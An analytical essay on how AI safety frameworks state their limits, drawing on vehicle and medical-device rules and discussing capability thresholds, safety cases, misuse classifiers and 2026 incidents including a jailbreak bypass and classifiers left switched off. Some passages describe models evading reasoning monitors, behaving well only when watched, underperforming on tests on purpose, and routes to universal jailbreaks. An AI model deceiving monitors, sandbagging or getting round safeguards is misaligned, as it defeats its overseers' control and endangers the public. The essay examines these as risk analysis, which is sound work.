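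The car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop within its domain if the driver doesn't respond. At 60 km/h it covers about 167 metres in ten seconds, and braking gently to a stop, at 2 metres per second squared, takes another 69 metres. A developer that gives the driver ten seconds to respond must therefore have the car issue its request at least 236 metres before the domain ends. This is straightforward at the end of a mapped road but may be impossible at the edge of a fog bank. If the car can't give that much warning, it has to slow down in conditions outside its domain, so the developer needs evidence that it can drive there safely for long enough to stop.

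Another weakness of the method is that a vehicle can detect only the departures its designers thought to measure. If pedestrians start using a new kind of scooter that the cameras often miss, the road, weather and speed may all be within their limits while the safety argument is no longer true.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly by the engineer Philip Koopman, deals with this problem by requiring manufacturers to collect data from their fleets in service, compare it with the safety case and act on any violation. Manufacturers can often send a correction to every vehicle over the air before anyone is harmed. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists several reasons why the safety case for an autonomous product may become invalid, including frequent software updates, rare situations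 that nobody foresaw and changes in the environment.

The measurements are called safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians one sensor fails to detect, from lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions. It also warns against applying the term to measures unrelated to safety, such as ride smoothness. Koopman's sharper definition ties each indicator to a particular claim in the safety case and to a threshold, so the indicator can serve as a trigger.

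Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a vehicle's cameras miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and that a laser sensor independently misses one in 1,000 as well. The fleet passes 200,000 pedestrians a month, so the cameras should miss no more than about 200, give or take about 14 by chance. In November they miss 320, so the claim about the cameras is very probably false, even if nobody has been hurt.

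The manufacturer would have learned this far more slowly from collisions. Both sensors would miss the same pedestrian once every five months on average on the original figures, and about once every three months with the worse cameras. Many of those pedestrians would not be in the vehicle's path. It could take years of collision records to tell the two rates apart.

The leading indicator, however, omits pedestrians missed by both sensors, because the manufacturer finds the cameras' misses by looking for pedestrians detected only by the laser. The data can therefore show that the cameras are getting worse, but cannot alone confirm that the two sensors fail independently, which the backup depends on. AI developers face the same problem when they estimate how much a classifier misses by checking it against a second classifier.

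### Approving changes to medical software in advance

In the examples so far, only the product's surroundings changed, but software that learns from data also changes when its manufacturer retrains it. In the United States, manufacturers must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Repeated applications would discourage frequent improvements. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes along with the original device, according to *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

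The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer should propose such changes for a device that uses AI. The plan has three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

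One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Healthcare Dive reports that the manufacturer might propose to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the approved plan, according to the engineering company StarFish Medical, the software's sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) has to stay within "non-inferiority margins", which set the largest drop allowed.

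Suppose the approved version detects 95% of unstable patients and the plan allows updates to lower that rate by up to two percentage points. The manufacturer can release an update that detects 94% and raises fewer false alarms, but it can't use the plan to release one that detects 92%, even if false alarms fall by half.

The plan must also fix the version against which the manufacturer measures the loss. If each update had to match only the previous one, five updates that each lost one point would reduce sensitivity to 90% without breaking the two-point rule. NASA's margin for O-ring damage shifted in a similar way. The FDA guards against a related drift when a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan.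 A modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

For each update, the manufacturer checks that the plan describes the change and that its staff followed the protocol. If both are true, it records the change and releases it. If the plan describes the change but the staff did not follow the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation. Failing a pass mark counts as a deviation from the plan, but deciding not to make a planned change does not. The guidance isn't binding, but selling a device that deviates from its approved plan would generally break the law, and the FDA can seek to seize the device.

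The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It expects test data to be independent of the training data, and generally to come from different sites. It will consider plans that include automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on them. If the software is to adapt differently in each hospital, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify a difference. Manufacturers should also tell users that the device has a change plan and how each update affects its performance. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review.

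This system depends on the manufacturer knowing what the device is for. An intensive-care monitor has a defined task and a sensitivity that testers can measure before and after retraining. Retraining a general-purpose model may give it abilities that nobody planned, so its developer could not list all the changes in advance. The developer could still specify which tests a new version must pass before the safety claims made for the old version carry over to it.

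## Capability thresholds in the first AI safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

When AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, they could not list what their future models would be able to do, so they wrote rules requiring certain protections to be in place if a model reached a certain level of ability.

The companies presented these capability thresholds as plans for the future, but a company that requires stronger protection above a threshold also implies that its current protection is good enough only below it.

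### If-then rules at three companies

Anthropic's September 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on American rules for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at this level might provide some information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful.

A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anyone can check the second condition against a test score, but the first needs expert judgement, and Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about the threat models.

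The policy also limited the threats and deployment conditions it covered. ASL-2 security was meant to stop opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security was meant to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state groups could steal the model, and expensive even for a government to do so. Anthropic ran a classifier for harmful content on its services but reserved the option to turn it off for a few extremely low-risk uses. These passages supplied much of an operating envelope, though Anthropic had not combined them into one.

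The definition of ASL-3 included a safety margin. It also covered models that could reach the threshold after further work costing less than 1% of their total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was $1 million. A finding that such a model was below ASL-3 therefore did not rule out that a thief could bring it to the threshold by spending $5 million.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities outpaced its protections. It also promised to define tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the conditional structure but separated the capability thresholds more clearly from the standards of protection required when a model reached them.

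OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that rated high or lower. Because the rating took safeguards into account, a medium rating for a chat service would not apply to the same model without its filters.

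The beta also described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a team effort to look for new ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found no comparable commitment in OpenAI's Version 2, from April 2025. That version has two thresholds, High and Critical.

Google DeepMind adopted its framework in May 2024, making it the third leading developer to have one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. The framework's main thresholds are called critical capability levels. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities each would require. In the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts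 as an acceptable risk. This assumes that the company has found all the important routes to harm, much as Anthropic's 2026 argument about misalignment depends on its threat modelling.

All three frameworks have since changed. Anthropic's is at version 3.4, and version 3 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind's is at version 3.1, published in April 2026, which added "tracked" levels for significant risks that arise below the critical levels. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes OpenAI's Version 2 and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

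### How often to test again

A threshold is of little use if a model can pass it between tests. The first frameworks therefore set intervals for retesting, measured partly in "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computation, each operation done with that method counts double.

| Framework | Retest after this much growth | Retest after this much time |
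|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | 4 times the effective compute | 3 months |
| OpenAI, beta (2023) | 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 (2024) | 6 times the effective compute | 3 months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | 4 times the effective compute | 6 months of improvements after training |

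The intervals in months were needed because a model can become more capable without a new training run, as users find better prompts and programmers build scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

Anthropic's first policy combined a testing interval with a safety margin. The company aimed to set its warning threshold so that effective compute could still grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and the danger begins at 600. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test comes at four times that compute, or 396 units. The model is then past the threshold but still below the danger level. Anthropic could continue training while it completed its evaluation, but only until effective compute had grown by another 50%, to 594 units.

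How long the sixfold buffer lasts depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year (an invented rate), the company tests about every seven months and has about two months to respond after the alarm. If it grows a hundredfold, the company has to test every three and a half months and has only one month to respond. A six-week evaluation fits within the response time only at the slower rate.

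The compute interval also relies on the assumption that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, which is examined later with the evidence on where techniques stop working. The intervals in months are a cruder guess. When Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, prompting and scaffolding had twice as long to improve between tests. The longer interval is safe if the margin covers six months of these gains, but nobody can measure the gains in advance.

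By late 2025 most companies had no firm schedule for testing. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI no marks for testing frequency and gave full marks only to Anthropic, whose policy scheduled tests by both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean technology company, came next, with a rule to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

When Google DeepMind updates a released model, it now first checks for meaningful new abilities or a material improvement in performance. If it finds either, it asks whether the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, and it does a full reassessment only if the answer is yes. This ties retesting to the safety argument more directly than a fixed schedule does, but it gives outsiders no date or number to check.

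Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, meant to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may test more often, or adjust the alerts, if progress makes its safety buffer too small. It may also change an alert that a model has already reached, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Such a change is reasonable if the original alert was too cautious. But NASA also revised its limits on O-ring damage after flights had exceeded them, and the revised limits looked reasonable to the people who set them. An outsider could tell a justified change from one like NASA's only if the company published the old threshold, the new one and its reasons.

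### A monitor that may stop being enough

Most of these rules tie a whole set of protections to a threshold. For one technique, Google DeepMind also described the capability that might defeat it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A developer can have a second program, called a monitor, read this reasoning and flag any sign that the model is working against its instructions. The method depends on the model having to write down its plans to carry them out, and on the monitor being able to understand what the model writes.

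Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an initial protection against deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend. The thresholds concerned "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps, such as avoiding oversight, would serve a goal. The framework proposed monitoring for the first level, at which a model might be able to undermine human control if nobody took further precautions. Once a model could reason effectively in ways that humans could not monitor, more protection might be necessary, and Google DeepMind was still researching what that would be.

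This is close to the kind of declaration of limitation the Ariane inquiry wanted. It names a technique, the level of ability at which the technique may no longer be enough, and the lack of a ready replacement. But the limit is much less exact than the largest number a guidance computer can convert. It is also hard to test for, because a model that can hide its reasoning from a monitor might hide that ability from a tester.

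In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, Google DeepMind described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and illustrative, and set no explicit rule for deciding when the risk was acceptable.

Version 3.1 does have such a rule. It combines misalignment with the risks of automating AI research and sets a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances. Google DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at this level if it judges either that its protections have reduced the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The company must decide this before external release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

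The acceptance rule doesn't specify any particular technique, so a reader can't tell when monitoring of written reasoning would stop being adequate. The framework has improved in one respect, because reaching the level now has consequences. The second route to acceptance also changes what the company has to prove, since it requires evidence about the model's tendencies rather than evidence that a monitor works.

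### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, each suited to a different range of capability.

| Argument | Central claim | Where it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Below the level at which it could do serious harm |
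| Control | Outside measures would stop it from causing one | Above that level, but below the one at which it could defeat the measures |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably will not | In principle at any level, if developers can find convincing evidence |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers have judged the system safe | Only where advisers are both capable enough to judge and trustworthy |

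The ranges have no fixed numbers because they depend on the threat and the deployment. A model might be too weak to design a weapon but strong enough to sabotage its developer's software. Its safety case would then need an inability argument for the first threat and a different kind of argument for the second.

Inability arguments are the easiest to make, and the early frameworks relied on them heavily. Buhl and colleagues consider these arguments relatively well established but expect them to matter less as models improve. They still list several unsolved problems, including how to account for improvements after release and how to handle harms that don't depend on a single dangerous ability.

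A control argument can fail when only the model has changed. Suppose an act of sabotage takes three steps, and a monitor has a 98% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that all three get through is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. If a more capable model disguises its actions well enough that the monitor catches only half of them, the chance rises to 12.5%. A developer that used the first figure for the second model would be reusing a result outside its range, as the Ariane engineers did.

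Trustworthiness has no obvious upper limit, but the evidence for it may get weaker as models improve, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only while someone is watching. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect developers to need evidence from the model's internals or training as well as from its behaviour. When they wrote in 2024, nobody understood the mechanisms inside these models well enough for this.

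Unlike the other arguments, deference requires a minimum capability. An AI adviser that understands the system no better than its human developers adds little. One that understands it much better may be hard for people to check, so developers need an independent reason to trust it. If that reason comes from earlier tests of the adviser, deference also has the weaknesses of the trustworthiness argument.

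Developers can combine these arguments. If they aren't certain that a model is too weak to cause harm, they can add controls in case it is stronger than the tests indicated. But both arguments may fail if they rely on the same test results and the model deliberately did badly on the tests.

### What the scope of an AI safety case would contain

For the scope of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues propose a list that gathers conditions the early frameworks left scattered:

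| Part of the scope | What the developer records | Examples from Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System specification | Architecture, training, safeguards and access | A model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ operations, open to anyone with a free account |
| Permitted changes | Which changes the case covers and which require an update | Further fine-tuning, or access for more people |
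| Time limit | How long the case remains valid | Two years |
| Assumptions | Conditions that the argument takes for granted | A safeguard resists jailbreaks |
| Excluded uses | Uses that the case does not cover | Medical diagnosis |

A developer that excludes a use may also have to explain how it will prevent that use, because telling users not to ask for a medical diagnosis doesn't stop them from asking. The railway rule that a condition needs a recipient who can carry it out applies here too.

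In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues add two allowances to the model's capabilities. One covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding. The other covers additional training with just over 10% of the computation used in the original training run, which for their example would be about 10²⁵ operations. If either gain exceeds its allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

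Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of a dangerous skill, and the developer has set the limit at 60. It forecasts that a year of better prompting will add 8 points and the permitted training 5. The total is 53, so the case holds with 7 points to spare. (All these scores are invented.)

Suppose users find a new prompting method in March that adds 8 points at once. This uses up the first allowance with nine months remaining. The year is only a forecast of how quickly people will learn to get more out of the model, so the developer has to keep measuring the actual gains. The calculation also assumes that the gains from prompting and extra training can be added together. If the extra training makes the model respond better to prompting, the two might add 25 points instead of 13, and the case would fail even though neither change alone would have broken it.

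Another weakness of an allowance based on computation is that it limits the amount of training but not its subject. A small amount of fine-tuning on laboratory protocols could matter more for this test than a larger amount on customer service. The developer would need to restrict the type of training as well, or repeat the test after each round.

The scope of a safety case is especially hard to define for a general-purpose model, so Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to make safety cases for particular applications instead of general release. They also note that a wider scope would benefit both companies and society if developers could support it. The choice is partly commercial, because a narrow case is easier to defend but covers fewer customers.

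### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% to 35% in the original December 2025 edition, but Stelling and colleagues later revised some of these scores. The table gives the revised overall scores, along with two criteria that directly concern stating limits.

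| Company | Overall | How often it retests models | Whether it states underlying assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 100% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 10% |
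| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The last column covers only protection against loss of control, meaning harm from the model's own actions. To score well, a company had to list the technical assumptions behind its planned methods and present evidence for them. One such assumption is that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its decisions. Google DeepMind scored highest because it acknowledged that its methods rest on assumptions about a model's tendencies, but it did not list the assumptions behind each method.

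These scores measure only what companies wrote in one kind of document, so a company that explains its assumptions in a system card would get no credit for that. They also don't measure whether a rule is good. Naver scored 90% for testing frequency by setting an interval of three months, whether or not that is short enough. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

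Even so, where companies put the information does not easily explain the low scores, because no company gave a figure for the most risk it would accept. Without that figure, *r* in the earlier formula, nobody outside the companies could check whether the remaining risk was below it.

Some limits also became vaguer. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Under version 2.0, the company would also update its safety cases through further testing and revised threat models, whereas under version 3.0 it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's Grok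 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

Other limits came to depend on competitors. In 2023 Anthropic stated that it would not relax its protections merely because other companies' language models were just as dangerous, since that could start a race to the bottom. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had a clause allowing it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones, though it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly. Google DeepMind now considers what other public models can do when deciding whether to release its own. One argument for this is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But a company's limit can then change even when its model and safeguards have not, and a customer would have to follow the whole industry to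 know the current limit.

The criterion for stated assumptions accounts for only 0.75% of the total score, so a company that went from listing none of its assumptions to listing and testing all of them would gain less than one percentage point.

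## Safeguards against misuse: which attackers, users and models, 2025 to 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for ASL-3, so the company applied the stronger protections as a precaution. It explained them in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which come much closer than its policy had to stating the limits within which the protections are claimed to work.

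### Which weapons, which attackers, which attacks

A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the new classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. For the other three kinds, Opus 4 relied on older protections, such as training the model to refuse.

Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making such a weapon takes many steps and often goes wrong. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. It was much less worried about jailbreaks that worked on only one question or badly degraded the model's answers. It also did not design the safeguards to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

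Anthropic considered seven ways an attacker might still get sustained help. It thought the most likely was finding a highly effective universal jailbreak by searching the internet. It expected such jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. The other routes included buying a secret jailbreak, exploiting a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers, and stealing the model. Anthropic judged all of these unlikely.

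Anthropic also said its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance and against weapons made by methods it had not prioritised. Outsiders can't tell where the second limit lies, because Anthropic kept the prioritised methods secret to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, which is a sensible reason.

Anthropic's express exclusions are in the other half of ASL-3, which protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. Until Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy on 14 May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The exclusions don't apply to people who misuse the model through the chat service, but they still affect the risk of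 misuse because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

The best evidence for the classifiers came from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. But the challenge used earlier classifiers and concerned a different kind of weapon. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to defeat, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests. When it replayed attacks collected from an early version, the new system blocked 98.3% and the older one 93.1%. This result is reassuring about known attacks, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that people would devise against the new system.

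Anthropic also listed developments that would make it re-examine its argument, including leaked customer credentials, safeguards that differ between products, and evidence that universal jailbreaks are worth more than the $26,000 it paid for the best ones. If a change could materially weaken the argument, a named officer had to investigate and act within 30 days. The officer also had to consider the whole list before Anthropic launched a new model, product or form of access. Few of these triggers include a number. Anthropic set no numerical limit on the remaining risk, because it thought nobody could estimate that risk with confidence.

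### From hours of effort to a level of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could try to show that its model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm each year. The attackers it considers are novices who each have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to know. A red team then tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how long each member takes to get a given number of answers. The developer tests account bans separately. During the main test it bans nobody, but adds the delay each ban would have caused.

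Next, experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. They make this last estimate twice, once for novices with no AI model and once for novices with an unprotected one. Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time:

*p*(safeguarded model, *w* + *e* days) = *p*(unprotected model, *w* days)

Here *w* is the time a novice spends on the project itself, *e* is the time needed to get past the safeguards for the answers that this work requires, and *p* is the chance of success. Suppose ten novices a year each give up after 100 days. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

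| Situation | Days evading safeguards | Days on the project | Each novice's chance | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Model with safeguards | 50 | 50 | 0.05% | 0.005 |
| Same model after a universal jailbreak | 0 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.05 |

The safeguarded model adds 0.004 attacks a year to the number that would happen anyway. If an attack kills 1,000 people on average, that is four expected deaths a year. A developer with a limit of 0.01 additional attacks a year could release the model. After a universal jailbreak, the increase would be 0.049, almost five times the limit.

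Risk would not reach that level as soon as the jailbreak appeared, because novices would still need time to do the work. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to pass the threshold after the safeguards failed completely. The developer in their paper promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, and keeps its red team working throughout the deployment to notice failures in time. The argument therefore works only for slow attacks. If a few answers could lead to serious harm within days, a month would be too long. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

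They concede that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose values that overstate the risk, which is harder for some assumptions than for others. The model assumes that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected AI model. A real attacker might skip the questions that the classifier guards best and find those answers in a textbook, which would make *e* much smaller. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although easy access might tempt more people to try.

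Two further assumptions limit where a developer can use the result. The first is that red team members are more capable on average than the attackers, which is plausible if the attackers are novices but not if they work for a state laboratory. The second is that the safeguards stay in place. In the example, the evidence for this is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. This evidence does not cover the developer switching them off by mistake.

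Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is probably more useful for showing whether risk has risen since last month than for estimating expected deaths. Even so, a developer can use it to turn "50 hours to find a jailbreak" into a risk estimate and compare that with a limit.

### One model for different users

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, each with a different combination of safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of approved organisations, initially cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers access with a third combination of safeguards.

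| Users | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General public | On | On |
| Approved cyberdefenders | Off | On |
| Approved biology researchers (planned) | On | Off |

When Fable's classifiers detect a request in a protected area, a less capable model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A blocked attacker can still get whatever help the weaker model will give, so the safety argument for Fable depends partly on the safety argument for Opus.

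Capability tests of the underlying model apply to all three groups of users, but evidence about the classifiers applies only where the classifiers are on. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic also published results in which Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, but those tests represent only users who ask openly and don't try to evade the safeguards, which is the easiest case for a classifier.

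For approved users, the evidence instead has to show whether Anthropic can tell a genuine security team from an impostor, and whether that team keeps its credentials safe. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests.

The limits of a safeguard can change even when the model does not. At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable from answering almost all biology questions because it had not yet built a more precise classifier. In August it introduced one that reduced how often biology-related requests were switched to a weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable could then explain a patient's laboratory results, for example, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. A description of the safeguards from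 June was therefore out of date by mid-August.

### Known weapons, new weapons and a reworded threshold

In 2025 Anthropic was mainly concerned with novice attackers, but in the August 2026 announcement it explained the breadth of its biology safeguards partly by pointing to sophisticated attackers who can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A safety case built around novices with $30,000 would not cover such attackers.

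Anthropic's policy now has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The company treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns novices and known weapons. Those models include Claude Opus 5.5, according to its September 2026 system card.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, reproduces the earlier wording, under which a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers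 but concluded that they do not meet the new definition.

The company's models might well have met the old threshold. There is a case for the change, since any good research tool significantly helps a team of scientists, and a threshold that every such tool crosses is of little use. But a company invites suspicion when it rewords a limit that its models may already have exceeded. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help.

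Anthropic rated the risk from both kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones, according to a news story carried by Webull, a trading platform. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic estimated that each capable group has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, and that an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the chance that somebody uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade. With about ten such groups, these figures multiply to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range that matches the extremes Mowshowitz quotes from the report. He thinks even the top of the range is too low.

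In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with different safeguards, and judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If he is right, finding that one version is below the threshold offers little assurance about the next.

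### June 2026: a bypass and a ban

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, as DW reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of what followed.

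Fable's safeguards depended on its classifiers recognising the requests they were designed to block, and that condition failed. Anthropic argued that its more important claim, that Fable gives attackers no unusual hacking ability, was still true. In its tests of other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing that wasn't already available.

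Anthropic also argued that the bypass was minor because its classifiers have a safety margin. They are meant to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a further band of probably harmless ones. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable than for earlier models, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. But Anthropic's own example of an ambiguous request is a request to find security vulnerabilities, which is what the Amazon researchers got the model to do. The bypass therefore seems to have got past the whole margin, even if it produced only the routine defensive work that Anthropic describes.

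Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how serious a bypass had to be before a model should be withdrawn. Anthropic could reasonably treat the finding as a fault to repair, and the government could reasonably treat it as evidence that the safeguards did not work. Users lost access while the two sides worked this out.

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique. Anthropic also said that government testers had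 examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first of these.

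Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Waiting for such an attack would be very late, so a useful severity scale would also need to specify a response to jailbreaks that could cause this damage but have not yet done so.

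### Eleven months without classifiers

The gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 was less visible than the June bypass and lasted much longer. Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms these contractors used, so nobody there needed to bypass them.

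The Next Web traces the fault to a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the novices described by the lower threshold. The safety argument required that the classifiers run wherever outsiders could reach the model, and that anyone exempt from them had passed a careful check. Both conditions therefore failed at once. The missing logs made this worse because Anthropic's monitoring could not flag conversations it never received.

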